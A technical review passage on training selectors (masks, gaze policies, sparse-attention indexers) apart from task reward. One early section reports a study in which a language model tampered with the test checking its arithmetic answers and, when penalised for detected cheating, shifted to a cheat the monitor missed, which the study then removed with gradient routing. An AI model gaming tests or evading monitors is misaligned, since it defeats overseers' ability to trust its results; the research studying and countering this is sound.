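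*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) lets the backward pass run normally and then sets the gradients of the protected parameters to zero. The original method blocked the signal at the units' outputs, which distorted learning in earlier layers and failed to protect some of the weights it was meant to protect. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, confined its biology knowledge to a small region and deleted that region. An attacker needed 92 million words or word fragments of biology text to restore the knowledge, compared with 13 million for a standard method that suppresses knowledge after training. The new method needed 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

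The choice between the two kinds of mask matters when an earlier network supplies the selector's input. If developers zero only the gradients of the selector's own parameters, the task signal still passes through the selector to that network, which can then learn features that steer the selector towards whatever helps the task. A stop-gradient on the selector's output blocks this path as well.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) scaled routing up to models with 5 billion parameters. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code each had a removable module. One training run produced a model that could be switched between five configurations, each performing much like a separate model trained without the corresponding data. Anthropic collaborated on the research but has not applied the method to its production models.

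*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the follow-up most relevant to task reward. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by tampering with the test that checked its answer. A monitor caught one kind of cheating and missed the others. When they lowered the reward for cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped cheating that way and learned a kind the monitor missed, which it used in about 26% of its attempts.

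Ward and colleagues then took the monitor out of the reward and used it only to select which parameters each attempt could update. Flagged attempts trained a disposable set of added units. Before they deleted those units, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, cheating of all kinds was close to zero, and on a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Evading the monitor earned no extra reward, so the model had no incentive to learn to do it. The same reasoning supports not training a selector on task reward, although in this experiment reward from every unflagged attempt still trained the units they kept.

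## Do masks learned without reward help an agent?

An attention mask gives each location in an image a weight between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the image's features multiplied by those weights. In tests on Atari games, masks trained without reward have usually helped agents learn faster, and a few have worked in games they were not trained on. The best evidence comes from experiments that kept the mask fixed while the agent learned, because task reward can influence the mask if the two are trained together.

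### Rebuilding one frame from another

Suppose a robot's camera takes a picture of a table, someone moves the cup from left to right, and the camera takes a second picture. A network that has to rebuild the second picture can copy most of it from the first, since the table and the wall look the same. It needs new information only about the cup. *Self-Supervised Attention-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Khetarpal and Precup, 2021) uses this idea to train a mask on pairs of video game frames. The first frame in each pair is the source and the second is the target.

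An encoder turns each frame into a grid of features, F_s for the source and F_t for the target. A mask generator, which is the selector here, gives each location in the grid a weight, m_s or m_t. The two sets of features are then combined:

F = (1 − m_s)(1 − m_t)·F_s + m_t·F_t

A decoder rebuilds the target from F. The features come from the target at the cup's new position, where m_t is 1, and from the source wherever both masks are 0. At the cup's old position, m_s is 1 and m_t is 0, so both terms are 0 and the decoder has to fill in the table from its surroundings. Without the factor (1 − m_s), the cup would appear in both places.

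The training loss has three terms:

L_self = ‖x̂ − x_t‖²_δ + ‖x̂_auto − x_t‖² + λ·Σm_t

The first is the squared difference between the rebuilt frame x̂ and the real target x_t, excluding pixels whose squared error is below a threshold δ. The second is the error when the decoder works from the target's own features, which keeps those features informative. The third is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the mask's weights multiplied by λ.

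Without the penalty, the mask could simply be 1 everywhere. The decoder would then receive all the target's features and wouldn't need the source. Such a mask wouldn't help an agent, because multiplying features by 1 doesn't change them.

An example with invented numbers shows what the two settings do. Suppose one grid location covers 100 pixels and λ is 0.2. Opening the mask at that location adds a penalty of 0.2, so it helps only if it reduces the error by more than 0.2. If copying bare table over the cup's new position would leave an error of 4.5, the mask opens there. With λ at 5, the penalty would exceed that error, and the mask would leave out the cup as well.

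Suppose the light dims slightly, which adds 0.004 to each pixel's squared error. Over 100 pixels the total is 0.4, enough to open the mask on a blank wall. Setting δ to 0.01 prevents this because each pixel's error then counts as zero, but it can also hide a faint object.

In *Self-supervised Attention Learning for Robot Control*, Cong and Shi train an attention map in much the same way, by moving features between two images and minimising the reconstruction error.

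### Results on Atari games

Wu and colleagues gave the mask m to an agent trained by A2C, a policy-gradient method. The agent's own image-processing network produces features f, and its policy receives m·f instead of f.

Wu and colleagues first trained the mask and the agent together, one game at a time, using pairs of frames from the agent's own play. They tested six games, with five runs each, for 10 million steps. In all six, the agent learned faster and scored higher with the mask than without it. The mask also helped a different learning algorithm, ACKTR, in the four games they tried.

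In all four games tested, the mask with the reconstruction loss beat both a mask trained on task reward alone and no mask at all. The reward-trained mask helped in some games but did worse than no mask in others.

This looks like evidence for keeping reward out, but the single-game experiments do not establish it. The total loss in those runs was

L = L_RL + L_self

where L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss. The policy receives m·f, so the gradient of L_RL can flow back through m into the mask generator. The paper describes no stop-gradient there. As described, then, the experiment compares a mask trained on reward with a mask trained on reward plus reconstruction. The first also had no sparsity penalty, so it had less pressure to leave anything out. Replacing m·f with sg(m)·f would have separated the two losses.

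Reward-trained masks aren't always a weak option either. In *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, Senapati and Hanna propose a mask trained only on the reinforcement-learning objective, partly because extra objectives make the algorithm more complex. Their mask is simpler than Wu and colleagues' because its weights are the same in every situation.

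Two further experiments separated the mask's training from task reward. In one, Wu and colleagues trained a single mask on frames from Asteroids, Assault and Ms Pacman, collected by a policy that pressed buttons at random. Neither the mask's loss nor its training frames depended on success at the games. They then fixed the mask's parameters and trained a new agent on each game. These agents did nearly as well as agents that had trained together with their masks on one game. Reward therefore probably contributed little to the jointly trained masks, although the two kinds of mask also learned from different frames.

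The other experiment tested masks on unfamiliar games. A mask trained on JourneyEscape and then fixed helped an agent learn Asteroids, and one trained on Assault helped with Carnival. In both cases the agent clearly outperformed one with no mask. But two pairs of games are a small sample, and Wu and colleagues attribute the transfer to visual similarities between the games. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) points out that removing information helps an agent generalise reliably only if the method of removal also generalises.

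Wu and colleagues also checked whether the masks pick out objects, by comparing the highest-weighted locations with the objects' true positions. In Ms Pacman, the mask found 72% of the objects, and 52% of the points it proposed were correct. Transporter, an earlier method that requires developers to fix the number of points in advance, scored 33% and 23%. In Frostbite, the two methods performed almost equally.

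### A self-supervised loss that depends on reward

Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze on the Prize*, describe their training signal as self-supervised, but that signal depends on how well the agent performs. Their agent controls a simulated robot arm. A small gaze module outputs five numbers that set the position and shape of one soft-edged oval on the image, and features outside the oval receive little weight.

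During training, the system stores the features of each view together with the return, the total reward from that episode. It then takes one stored view as an anchor and finds the 16 most similar views. From these it draws a positive example, which had a higher return than the anchor, and a negative example, which had a lower one. The loss is

max(0, D(anchor, positive) − D(anchor, negative) + α)

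where D measures how different two views are after the gaze has weighted them, and α is a margin of 0.5. The loss falls when the gaze settles on details that make the anchor look like the better outcome and unlike the worse one. A second term keeps the oval from becoming too small or too large.

No person labels anything, which is presumably why Lee and colleagues use the term. But the returns determine which view is positive and which is negative, so the labels depend on reward. Reward also affects training directly, because they add this loss to the reinforcement-learning loss. A stop-gradient on the stored features keeps the new loss from training the image-processing network, but the gaze module still learns from both losses.

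Using reward in this way worked well. When the robot had to poke a cube with a peg, an agent without gaze needed about 2.5 times as many steps as the full method to reach 50% success. In a harder task, pushing a T-shaped block into position, an agent whose gaze was trained on the reinforcement-learning loss alone was 1.17 times as efficient as one without gaze. Adding the return-based loss raised that to 1.87 times.

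### The reversed-reward test

The reversal test described earlier works for any loss. It flips the sign of every reward, holds the recorded images and the network's parameters fixed, and checks whether the loss changes.

The method of Lee and colleagues fails for the robot with the warning lamp. Three nearly identical views might come from episodes that earned 3, 4 and 0 points, with the lamp off in the first two and red in the third. If the 3-point view is the anchor, the 4-point view is the positive example and the 0-point view is the negative one.

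If the gaze highlights the lamp, the anchor might be 0.1 from the other view with the lamp off and 0.7 from the view with the lamp red. The loss is then max(0, 0.1 − 0.7 + 0.5) = 0. If the gaze ignores the lamp, both distances might be 0.1, making the loss 0.5. Reversing the reward changes the returns to −3, −4 and 0, so the positive and negative examples swap.

| | Loss if the gaze highlights the lamp | Loss if it ignores the lamp |
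|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reversed reward | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Training on the same images draws the gaze towards the lamp under the original reward and pushes it away under the reversed reward. The gaze fails the test because it depends on which outcomes the task rewards. Failing does not make a gaze dangerous, and here the original reward makes the robot more attentive to the warning.

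The reconstruction loss of Wu and colleagues does not depend on the reward, because it contains only pixels and mask weights. The summed loss in their single-game runs does, because it includes L_RL, whose gradient is not stopped. Echchahed and Castro's survey distinguishes whether reward influences a representation from whether the representation is trained jointly with the policy.

Some objectives depend on reward indirectly. In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) train masks that highlight the information behind an agent's decisions. Even if the mask's own loss contains no reward, the agent it explains learned from reward. An agent trained on the reversed reward would make different decisions, which would lead to a different mask. When labels come from another network, the test should include retraining that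 network.

An objective can also pass the sign-flip test and still use reward. Suppose a loss gives more weight to pairs of views whose returns are far apart, whichever is higher. Flipping the sign of every return leaves the gaps the same size, so the loss does not change. Shuffling the returns among the episodes would change the loss and reveal that it depends on reward. An objective may also depend on reward if it stops working when rewards are rare. Lee and colleagues report that their method has this limitation, because if nearly all episodes earn the same return, it has no better and worse outcomes to compare. A reconstruction loss on the same images would be unaffected.

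### Newer masks and keypoints

In *Unsupervised Salient Patch Selection for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Weng (2024) select parts of an image without using reward. They pretrain a network to fill in missing patches of Atari frames collected by random play. They then have it predict each of a frame's 144 patches from the neighboring patches alone, and keep those with the largest errors. The network memorizes the static background, so the patches it predicts badly are mostly moving objects such as Ms Pacman and the ghosts. The selected patches also include the score display and the count of remaining lives, which are hard to predict whether or not the agent needs them.

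This selection is hard, meaning each patch is either kept or dropped, and the number kept varies with the complexity of the frame. Jiang and Weng report that their agent learns more efficiently than competing methods when training data is limited.

A mask can also be made without any training on the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing object detector and blacks out everything outside the boxes it draws. Reward cannot affect this mask, because the masking rule is fixed. In six of twelve Atari games, agents that saw only the objects scored higher than agents that saw the whole screen. They scored lower in four and the same in two, and the differences were often small. A second version of the mask showed each object as a plain white box. The agents tested on the altered versions of River Raid below had trained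 only on the original game.

| Game | Whole screen | Objects only | White boxes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pacman | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 |
| BankHeist | 1,177 | 876 | 1,330 |
| River Raid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 |
| River Raid, new colors | 393 | 7,674 | 8,179 |
| River Raid, straight river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 |

In BankHeist, the objects-only agent did worse than the agent that saw the whole screen. The missing background can't be the whole reason, because the agent that saw white boxes lacked the same background and scored highest. In River Raid, new colors that ruined the ordinary agent's play barely affected the masked agents. However, the fixed mask also removes the river, which is not an object. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the agents learned the river's course by playing, which no longer helped when the river changed shape.

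Robotics researchers disagree about whether the task should influence what a robot looks at. Instead of a mask, many of their systems use keypoints, a small set of tracked points on an object. *ATK* (2025) argues that task objectives should inform the choice of keypoints, and selects the smallest set from which a policy can predict the right actions. *AFFORD2ACT* (2025) objects that choosing keypoints jointly with the policy can tie them to the training data.

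The results in *KeyGen* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fit that objection, though the paper doesn't compare the two approaches directly. Its loss spreads the keypoints out, keeps them near the object's surface and makes them agree between two partial scans of the same object. The loss doesn't depend on the robot's success, so it passes the reversed-reward test. People still supply some knowledge of the task through a written prompt that specifies which objects to pick out.

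Cao and colleagues trained each policy on a single object and tested it on twelve new objects of the same type. The robot received a three-dimensional scan of the object with or without the keypoints, so the keypoints added guidance without hiding any of the scan. With the keypoints, success on new objects rose from 45% to 56% for pouring from a mug, from 59% to 72% for putting away a knife, and from 68% to 74% for stacking bowls. On the training object, success stayed at 90% for pouring but fell from 90% to 85% for the knife and from 95% to 85% for the bowls. Those drops are one and two additional failures in 20 attempts, while each figure for new objects is based on 240 attempts.

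## What happens when a gaze policy is pretrained and then frozen?

A gaze policy decides which images the system receives, by moving a window over a scene or turning a camera, whereas a mask weights an image the system already has. The most direct way to keep task reward out of that decision is to train the gaze policy on an objective that contains no task reward, freeze its parameters, and only then train the task network on the glimpses it provides.

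Gaze policies trained without task reward usually still use reinforcement learning, because choosing where to point a window is a non-differentiable step. Developers compute the reward from the images themselves. In the few direct tests, gaze policies trained this way roughly matched or beat those trained on the task. However, those tests used small simulations or still scenes, and some of the task-trained policies were weak baselines.

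### A gaze that looks for surprise

Sahni and Isbell follow the three steps closely. Their main test is PhysEnv, a simulated world where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving enemies. A full frame is 84 by 84 pixels, but the agent gets only one glimpse before each move, through a 21-by-21 window that covers 6.25% of the frame.

Because a glimpse shows so little, the agent keeps a memory map μ, a grid that tracks what is probably where in the whole scene. Three learned operations maintain it:

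write: μʷ = C·B(W(o), μ) + (1 − C)·μ

step: μ_next = μ + S(μʷ, a)

reconstruct: τ = R(μ)

The write operation encodes the glimpse o and blends it into the map using a mask C, which is 1 under the window and 0 elsewhere, so the rest of the map does not change. The step operation advances the map by one moment, given the agent's action a, so an enemy outside the window keeps moving in memory. The reconstruct operation turns the map into a picture τ of the full scene.

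The selector chooses the window's location from the map as it stands before the glimpse. The task network chooses a move from the map after the glimpse. The selector's reward is the reconstruction error under the window:

r = ½ Σ (s_i − τ_i)²

where the sum runs over the pixels i under the window and s is the real frame. The memory trains on the same mismatch, but to reduce it. The selector therefore earns reward by finding the memory's mistakes, and the memory learns to stop making them.

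In a simpler gridworld, this contest led the window to shift its focus in an order that nobody had programmed. It went first to the walls, which are large and easy to find. Once the memory could predict the walls, the window followed the agent itself, which appeared in over 70% of glimpses at the peak. The window then moved on to the enemies, whose motion was hardest to learn.

### The link to mutual information

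Sahni and Isbell derive their reward from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here the two quantities are the window's location l and the next state of the whole scene, s′:

I(s′; l) = H(s′) − H(s′ | l)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The agent can't compute the first term because that requires averaging over every location it might have chosen, and it gets only one glimpse of each state. Sahni and Isbell therefore use the second term, which is small when a glimpse leaves little uncertainty about the scene.

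They assume that the agent's belief about each pixel is a bell curve of fixed width, centred on the reconstruction. The log-probability of the real scene is then, apart from a constant, −½ Σ (s′_i − τ′_i)², summed over the whole frame, so reducing uncertainty means reducing the reconstruction error at the next step. They argue that the agent does this best by looking where the error is largest now, because this gives the memory fresh information about the region it reconstructs worst. That holds only if seeing something makes it more predictable, which is not true of television static.

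The reward also includes a small bonus, with a weight of 0.001, for varying the choice of location. This bonus comes from a different expansion of mutual information, I = H(l) − H(l | s′). As Sahni and Isbell state, the sum of one term from each expansion is not mutual information. They also tried approximating mutual information itself, but in the gridworld this left the agent with a poorer picture of the full scene.

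### How the surprise-trained gaze performed

Sahni and Isbell trained the selector and the memory on recorded frames and actions without rewards, although in PhysEnv the recordings came from an agent that had already learned the game. They then froze both parts and trained the task network with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They compared this with agents whose gaze was trained on task reward, moved at random or always followed the agent's own position. The table gives the per-pixel error in reconstructing the full scene.

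| Gaze | Gridworld | PhysEnv |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on surprise | 0.00555 | 0.0521 |
| Random | 0.00767 | 0.0614 |
| Trained on task reward | 0.00827 | 0.0826 |
| Always on the agent | 0.01941 | 0.1186 |

In PhysEnv, reconstruction error was 15% lower with surprise-trained gaze than with random gaze, and 37% lower than with reward-trained gaze. This measure favors surprise-trained gaze, whose training reward is based on reconstruction error. Task performance is a fairer test. The agent with surprise-trained gaze earned more task reward than the agent with reward-trained gaze, though less than an agent that saw the full frame. The agent whose gaze window always followed its own position did not learn the task.

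Another version trained the selector, the memory and the task network together from scratch, still rewarding the selector for surprise. It did only slightly worse than the pretrained and frozen version, so the task network can learn while the gaze is still changing, at least here.

Reward-trained gaze may have failed in PhysEnv because the reward was uninformative, rather than because of task reward as such. The gaze stayed close to random, and Sahni and Isbell suspect that task reward gave it no clear signal about where to look. Kerr and colleagues' reward-trained camera did learn to search, but it received a reward at every step.

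The design of the memory also matters, because this memory learns only from what appears under the window, so a poor gaze also leaves it poorly trained. A task network with a different kind of memory might depend less on where the window went during training. In the gridworld, all the agents did about equally well at the task despite large differences in reconstruction error, probably because the task did not require an accurate reconstruction. The experiments show that training on surprise can produce a useful gaze for this memory in a small world with a few moving objects, but they leave open whether the ranking would hold in a cluttered room.

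### Completing a scene from a few glimpses

*Learning to Look Around* (Jayaraman and Grauman, 2017) uses a different objective, called observation completion. An agent takes a few glimpses of a scene and must then predict the views it hasn't seen. In one setting, it turns a camera inside a panoramic photograph divided into 40 views and can see six of them. In the other, it rotates a three-dimensional object with 84 possible views and can see four.

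A recurrent network combines the glimpses, a decoder predicts all the views, and a third part chooses the next direction. The loss L_T is the squared pixel error over all the views after the last glimpse T. Backpropagation trains the decoder and the memory, while the gaze learns by REINFORCE with the reward

R = −L_T

Training penalizes the decoder for its errors after every glimpse, but rewards the gaze policy based only on the final result. Jayaraman and Grauman chose this because they expected a reward at every step to favor glimpses that help immediately over ones that help later.

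Compared with a single view, the learned gaze cut the error on the panoramas by 41%, random gaze by 19%, and always making the largest allowed movement by 22%. Spreading the glimpses out therefore explains only part of the benefit. The learned gaze also beat random gaze on object types absent from its training.

### Moving the gaze to another task

Jayaraman and Grauman then tested whether this gaze policy would help a network that recognises scenes and objects. They trained the recognition network on random glimpses. At test time, the completion network chose every viewing direction, and the recognition network classified the scene or object from the resulting glimpses. Accuracy was about the same as for a system whose gaze policy was trained for recognition.

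Unlike in the usual third step, the recognition network never trains on the glimpses that the frozen gaze policy selects. The policy and the network are therefore trained entirely separately. This isolates the quality of the glimpses, because the network cannot adapt to how the policy selects them.

In *Emergence of Exploratory Look-Around Behaviors through Active Observation Completion*, Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman (2019) extended the test to four tasks: recognition, locating a light source, estimating the direction of a given view, and estimating an object's surface area. They also added two training helpers, called sidekicks, which can see the whole scene but don't use task reward. One rewards the gaze policy for visiting views from which the rest of the scene is easy to predict, and the other demonstrates informative sequences of glimpses.

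| Task | One view | Random gaze | Task-trained gaze | Completion-trained gaze | Completion with sidekicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene recognition, accuracy | 51.9% | 62.9% | 68.2% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Object recognition, accuracy | 83.6% | 88.5% | 88.6% | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| Light source, accuracy | 58.7% | 73.0% | 86.3% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| View direction, horizontal error | 75.7° | 66.2° | 51.4° | 50.0° | 47.1° |
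| Surface area, error (lower is better) | 21.2 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 18.8 | 18.1 |

The task-trained gaze had a clear lead only on the light source, by about three percentage points. Pixel error weights every part of an object equally, so it may undervalue the few views that show where the light comes from.

The other rows look like a draw or a small win for the completion-trained gaze, but some of these results are weak evidence about gaze. Object recognition was already easy from a single view, and large movements alone reached 89.1%. For view direction, the completion system compared the given view with its own reconstructions, so its lead partly reflects a decoder trained to produce them.

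Ramakrishnan and colleagues also found that simply repeating one movement while avoiding the floor and ceiling competed strongly with learned gaze, and sometimes beat the task-trained policy. Their own policies often settled on just two or three movements. Matching the task-trained policy is therefore weaker evidence for pretraining than matching the best gaze that task reward could produce.

The completion-trained gaze may also have performed worse because the task network was trained on random glimpses. Hassler and colleagues found that vision systems trained together with their gaze policy did better at classification and segmentation (labelling each pixel by what it shows) than systems trained on random locations, even when the latter received the learned gaze at test time. A task network therefore benefits from training on the kind of glimpses it will later receive. Freezing the gaze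 first and then training the task network on its glimpses would provide such training, but Hassler and colleagues did not test that order.

### Surprise now or completeness later

The surprise and completeness rewards can favor different glimpses. Suppose a robot has two glimpses left to predict a room, and its prediction is off by 9 units at the bookshelf and 4 at the doorway. Looking at the bookshelf corrects the 9 units there but reveals little about the rest of the room. Looking at the doorway corrects 4 units there and another 10 elsewhere, because it reveals that the room is a kitchen. The surprise reward is 9 for the bookshelf and 4 for the doorway, but the completeness reward is higher for the doorway, which lowers the total error by 14 instead of 9.

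Completeness is closer than surprise to what a later task needs, but it is harder to train on. The reward arrives only after the last glimpse, so training has to determine which glimpse contributed to it. Calculating completeness also requires the whole scene during training, while surprise requires only the pixels under the window. Completeness rewards a glimpse for its later effects, so it raises the question of planning more directly than surprise does.

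A reward at every step need not make the gaze short-sighted, however. Pardyl, Wronka and colleagues (2024), in *AdaGlimpse*, like Hassler and colleagues, reward each glimpse by the drop in loss, r_t = L_(t−1) − L_t. Over a whole episode these rewards add up to

(L_0 − L_1) + (L_1 − L_2) + … + (L_(T−1) − L_T) = L_0 − L_T

The intermediate losses cancel, so without discounting, a policy that maximises the total reward also minimises the final loss. In the robot's room, a first glimpse that lowers the error only slightly is still worth taking if it leads to a better second one. AdaGlimpse uses this formula with a reconstruction loss for one task and with classification or segmentation losses for others. Only the reconstruction version would train the gaze policy without task reward.

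### When a prediction reward was not enough

*Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability* gives the strongest evidence against relying on a reward-free objective. Its method, SUGARL, trains gaze and action together on task reward plus the reward, described earlier, for views that reveal the agent's action:

r = r_task + β·r_pred

Here r_pred = −(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the actual action based on the views, and β balances the two rewards. The penalty is 0.1 if the views make the action obvious and p is 0.9, but 0.8 if they hardly show its effect and p is 0.2.

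The paper reports that the gaze policy usually fails to learn from the prediction reward alone. The table shows average scores on six simulated movement tasks, normalised against the scores of an agent that sees the full 84-by-84 image.

| Gaze | 20-pixel window | 30-pixel window | 50-pixel window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both rewards | 0.686 | 0.717 | 1.052 |
| Random | 0.569 | 0.591 | 0.768 |
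| Without the shared reward | 0.377 | 0.446 | 0.355 |

Without the shared reward, the gaze policy did worse than random at every window size. On simulated robot arms, removing the shared reward lowered the scores for wiping a table and opening a door but raised the score for lifting a block.

This is consistent with Sahni and Isbell, because the two prediction rewards favor different views. SUGARL's reward favors views that show the agent's own movements, and such views may leave out what the agent has to reach. Similarly, in PhysEnv, a window that always followed the agent was useless for the task. The SUGARL experiments also trained gaze and action together, with shared image-processing layers, so they did not test a gaze policy that had finished training before the task began. Part of the reason for joint training was that pretraining a gaze policy without a task can require a lot of exploration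 data.

### What recent systems freeze

Several recent systems freeze one part before training another, but the frozen part is often not the gaze. *Self-supervised pretraining for an iterative image size agnostic vision transformer* (2026) describes a vision network that is trained without labels and then frozen. The gaze policy is trained afterwards, with the probability the system gives to the correct class as its reward. *ActGaze* (2026) trains a robot policy from demonstrations and freezes it, then trains the gaze by altering regions of the image and checking how the robot's planned action changes. In both systems, the gaze depends on the task even though the other part is frozen.

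*Gaze Prompts* (2026) comes closer to the three-step procedure. One network learns to predict where people looked, a robot policy trains separately, and no gradients pass between them. At run time the frozen gaze network draws a crosshair on the robot's main camera image. A bad prediction misdirects the robot, but the robot still sees the rest of the image. However, the training signal isn't self-supervised, because the gaze labels come from people, and it includes task knowledge, because people tend to look where their task requires.

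Another option is to pretrain without learning a gaze policy. *CanViT* (Berreby, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision network on a billion random glimpses from 13.2 million images. From each sequence of glimpses, the network learned to reproduce the description of the whole image produced by DINOv3, an existing vision model trained without labels. The frozen network then worked with several ways of choosing glimpses. On a standard segmentation test, its predicted regions overlapped the true ones by 38.5% after one glimpse and 45.9% after more glimpses, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system of this kind.

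Berreby and colleagues argue that with perfect vision and memory, any sensible gaze would reach the same accuracy after enough glimpses of a static scene. Results in *Glimpse-Attend-and-Explore* (Seifi, Jha and Tuytelaars, 2021) suggest that this can happen even with imperfect vision. After eight glimpses, the learned gaze was clearly better than random gaze for reconstructing images, but for segmentation the best version with random gaze scored almost the same as the learned one. If the choice of glimpse matters that little, freezing the gaze does little harm. The argument does not extend to changing scenes, where a robot that looks away from the door can miss a person walking in.

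On real robots, pretraining a gaze policy requires images of what the camera would have seen in any direction. Kerr and colleagues get them by recording demonstrations with a 360-degree camera. Hari and colleagues use a fixed wide-angle stereo camera and warp its images to simulate turning it, which works because turning a camera about its optical centre exposes no hidden surfaces. Both groups can then replay one demonstration with many different gazes.

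Kerr and colleagues found 72% (±13) success on the towel task with gaze pretraining and 62% (±14) without it, but these ranges overlap. They did not freeze the gaze policy after pretraining, so the comparison does not show how much the later training on task reward added. They also report that training gaze and arm together was much slower than ordinary training from demonstrations. Freezing the gaze policy would reduce this extra training time.

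In the partly frozen system of Hari and colleagues, the low-level gaze policy learned only from still images, yet it could follow moving objects once frozen. Its average pointing error was 3.5 cm. The network above it, which was trained on the arm's accuracy, learned to look at the first object before the grasp. While the arm handled a marker, this network sometimes directed the gaze to a pencil pouch that had been roughly straight ahead in every demonstration. Hari and colleagues suggest that the pouch served as a kind of anchor for the arm's movements. A gaze policy trained on surprise and then frozen would probably not have learned to look there, because the pouch hardly moved.

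## How do language models train the part that picks what to read?

Several large language models contain an indexer, a small selector that picks which earlier words the main attention will read. Without it, the main attention would read all of them. Developers train the indexer to imitate the main attention, rather than training it on how well the model does its task.

The decoupling here is on a much larger scale than in the gaze experiments, in models with up to hundreds of billions of parameters. The aim throughout is to process long texts with less computation by reading less of them. The separation is incomplete because the indexer imitates the attention of a network that is still being trained on the task.

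### Why long texts need sparse attention

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. In each attention layer, it compares each token with every earlier one to set the weights for soft attention, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length L. A text of 131,072 tokens (usually written 128K) contains about 8.6 billion pairs of tokens, and an ordinary model processes all of them in every layer.

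Sparse attention processes only some of the pairs. The simplest version pairs each token only with recent ones, so the model can miss information from much earlier in the text. *GLM-5* (2026), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, limited every second layer of a 9-billion-parameter model to a recent window and trained the model on another 190 billion tokens. On 128K-token texts from RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, the model scored 44.93, compared with 75.28 for full attention.

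An indexer instead chooses tokens by their content. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced the best-known design, DeepSeek Sparse Attention. Each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier tokens, which can be anywhere in the preceding text. For a 128K-token text, the main attention processes fewer than 270 million token pairs, about 32 times fewer than it would without the indexer.

The indexer still has to score every earlier token, so its computation grows with L². Each score takes little compute, but *IndexCache* (2026) points out that the total becomes a significant share of attention compute on very long texts. Much of the later work on indexers tries to reduce this computation.

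### How DeepSeek's indexer learns

For the current token t and an earlier token s, the indexer computes the score

I_(t,s) = Σ_j w_(t,j) · ReLU(q_(t,j) · k_s)

The sum runs over the indexer's heads, small scoring units that work in parallel. The query q and the weight w come from the current token, and the key k comes from the earlier one. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, if two heads have query-key products of 2 and −1, and weights of 0.5 and 0.8, the score is 0.5·2 + 0.8·0 = 1. The indexer ranks all earlier tokens by score, and the main attention reads only the top 2,048.

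The training target comes from the main attention, which also has many heads. For each token, the developers add up the attention weights across these heads and rescale the sums so that they total one. This gives a distribution p_t over the earlier tokens. The indexer's loss is the KL divergence between that target and the indexer's own scores, which the softmax function turns into shares that add up to one:

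L_indexer = Σ_t KL[ p_t ‖ softmax(I_t) ]

Suppose a manual mentions a spare key in a jar, and much later in the text the model has to complete the sentence "To open the shed, take the key from the". The table covers three earlier tokens and uses invented numbers and only two attention heads.

| | "shed" | "jar" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main attention, head A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Main attention, head B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
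| Target | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Indexer's shares | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Gradient on the indexer's score | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The loss here is 0.53. *StreamKL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this method attention distillation and shows that the gradient on each score is the indexer's share minus the target. Training therefore raises the score for "jar" and lowers the other two.

### Warm-up and sparse training

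DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, in two stages. In the warm-up stage, the main attention still read everything, and DeepSeek trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps on 2.1 billion tokens. In the second stage, it switched on top-k selection and trained both the main model and the indexer for 15,000 steps on 943.7 billion tokens, so that the main model could adapt to reading less.

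During sparse training, the indexer's loss covers only the tokens it has selected. Suppose the indexer in the example can pick only two tokens, and it picks "shed" and "the", leaving out "jar". If each attention head spreads its weight over those two in the same proportions as before, the target becomes 0.69 and 0.31. The indexer's shares become 0.67 and 0.33, so the loss falls from 0.53 to about 0.001 even though the most useful word is missing.

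The sparse loss can therefore improve the ranking among selected tokens, but it does not directly correct the score of a token the indexer has wrongly left out. Such a token can return only if other updates happen to raise its score. The warm-up is important because it is the only stage in which the loss compares all the tokens.

The warm-up takes a lot of computing resources for its length because it has to compute the full attention that the indexer is meant to replace. Liu and colleagues calculate that for a 64K text and 32 heads, storing both distributions takes 512 gigabytes, 3.6 times the memory of an Nvidia H200 processor. Their method avoids storing them by computing the loss piece by piece.

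DeepSeek reports no substantial loss of performance compared with the earlier model on short or long texts. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long texts, an experimental release with the same architecture scored four points higher than the earlier model.

### What blocks what

Three barriers separate the two training signals. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes all three for a similar design that selects blocks of 128 tokens instead of single tokens.

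| Training signal | Path it could take | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Language-modelling loss | Through the selection to the indexer | Top-k selection |
| Indexer's loss | Through the indexer's input to the main model | Stop-gradient on the input |
| Indexer's loss | Through the target to the main attention | Stop-gradient on the target |

The language-modelling loss measures how well the model predicts the next token. It is self-supervised, because the text contains the right answer, but it counts as task reward here because it measures the whole model's performance. The main attention uses the indexer's scores only for top-k selection, a hard choice that passes no gradient back to the indexer.

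Removing the two stop-gradients would let the indexer's loss affect the main model's training, but the language-modelling loss still would not reach the indexer's scores.

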